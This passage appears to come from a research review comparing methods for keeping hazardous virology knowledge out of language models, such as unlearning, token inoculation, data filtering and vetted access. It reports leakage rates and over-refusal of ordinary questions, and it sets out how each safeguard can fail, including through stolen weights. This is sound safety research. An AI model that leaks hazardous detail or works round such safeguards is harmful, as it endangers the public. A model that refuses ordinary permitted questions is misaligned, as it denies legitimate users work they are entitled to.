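Token inoculation preserved the most virology knowledge. RMU rarely led to refusals, and the wrong answers it produced could still be dangerous. Three language models judged the responses to hazardous questions, and at least one found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of responses with RMU, 6.9% with token inoculation and 3.5% with ordinary refusal training. Ordinary refusal training was therefore the safest by this measure, but it was also the least useful on harmless questions.

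Lee, Han and Yun measure precision with

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused).

A score of 1 means the model refuses only hazardous questions, and 0 means it refuses hazardous and ordinary questions equally often. From the table, token inoculation scores 1 − 30.1/87.9, or 0.66, and ordinary refusal training scores 0.49. That is a real improvement, but the model still refuses three in ten ordinary virology questions, which would frustrate a virologist. These figures come from a single training run per method and only 166 virology questions.

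To test whether knowledge causes the precision, the researchers varied the share of marked answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation supports their explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Training on false answers may also have disrupted the models in other ways. A more direct test would compare these models with one that had never learned the hazardous material.

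Rathi and Radford's experiment comes closer to that test. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everyday requests. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, though this depends on the filtering method.

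Telling medicine from everyday requests is easier than telling dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford suggest that their model needed only to recognize unfamiliar material. In their tests, filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. This fits Lee, Han and Yun's claim that fine distinctions within a subject require knowledge of it.

The main weakness of token inoculation is that it leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights. Lee, Han and Yun assume the developer keeps the weights private and controls the marker, and they acknowledge that an openly released model would need other defenses. Their scoring of sentences is also approximate, and changing the boundary between dangerous and harmless would require marking the sentences again and retraining the model.

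### Access for vetted users

A company that keeps its weights private could also give approved users more knowledge than everyone else. For a vaccine laboratory, it could in principle switch on the marker, or run a GRAM model with the virology module active. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a third option, in which the company filters the training data and lets trusted users' models consult a database of dual-use information. In that case, the models' ability to use information in a prompt is an advantage.

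These arrangements differ in what a thief would gain. Someone who stole a marked model's weights would get all the hazardous knowledge, as would someone who stole a GRAM model's weights along with its modules. A filtered model's weights would be much less useful to a thief without the database. But looking up facts may not replace the understanding a model gains from training on a subject, so the filtered model could also be less helpful to the laboratory.

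Vetting spares a company from having to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, but the company still has to identify dangerous users. A reply in the discussion of Roger's post notes that a company can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker. Vetting is likely to be easier in virology, where many legitimate users work for known institutions, than in cybersecurity, where anyone who writes software may need to find its flaws.

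The table sets out what each strategy needs to be localized.

| Strategy | What it needs to be localized | What happens when that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | Knowledge that changes to the weights can remove without affecting neighboring subjects | The knowledge stays hidden in the weights, or useful knowledge disappears with it |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | Behavior that unlearning can suppress selectively | The new model copies the damage to other abilities |
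| Data filtering | Text that a classifier can separate from useful text | The model learns from missed text or infers the answers, or it loses ordinary science |
| Compartments built during training (SGTM and GRAM) | Knowledge that a model can learn well without sharing many weights | The knowledge leaks into the shared weights, or the model learns the subject poorly |
| Removing only bottleneck details | A few essential facts that nobody can easily infer, look up or replace | The model or its user finds another route |
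| Marking knowledge and training refusal | Requests that the model can recognize as dangerous | The model refuses harmless questions or answers dangerous ones |
| Access for vetted users | Legitimate users whom the company can identify | Dangerous users gain access, or legitimate ones lose it |
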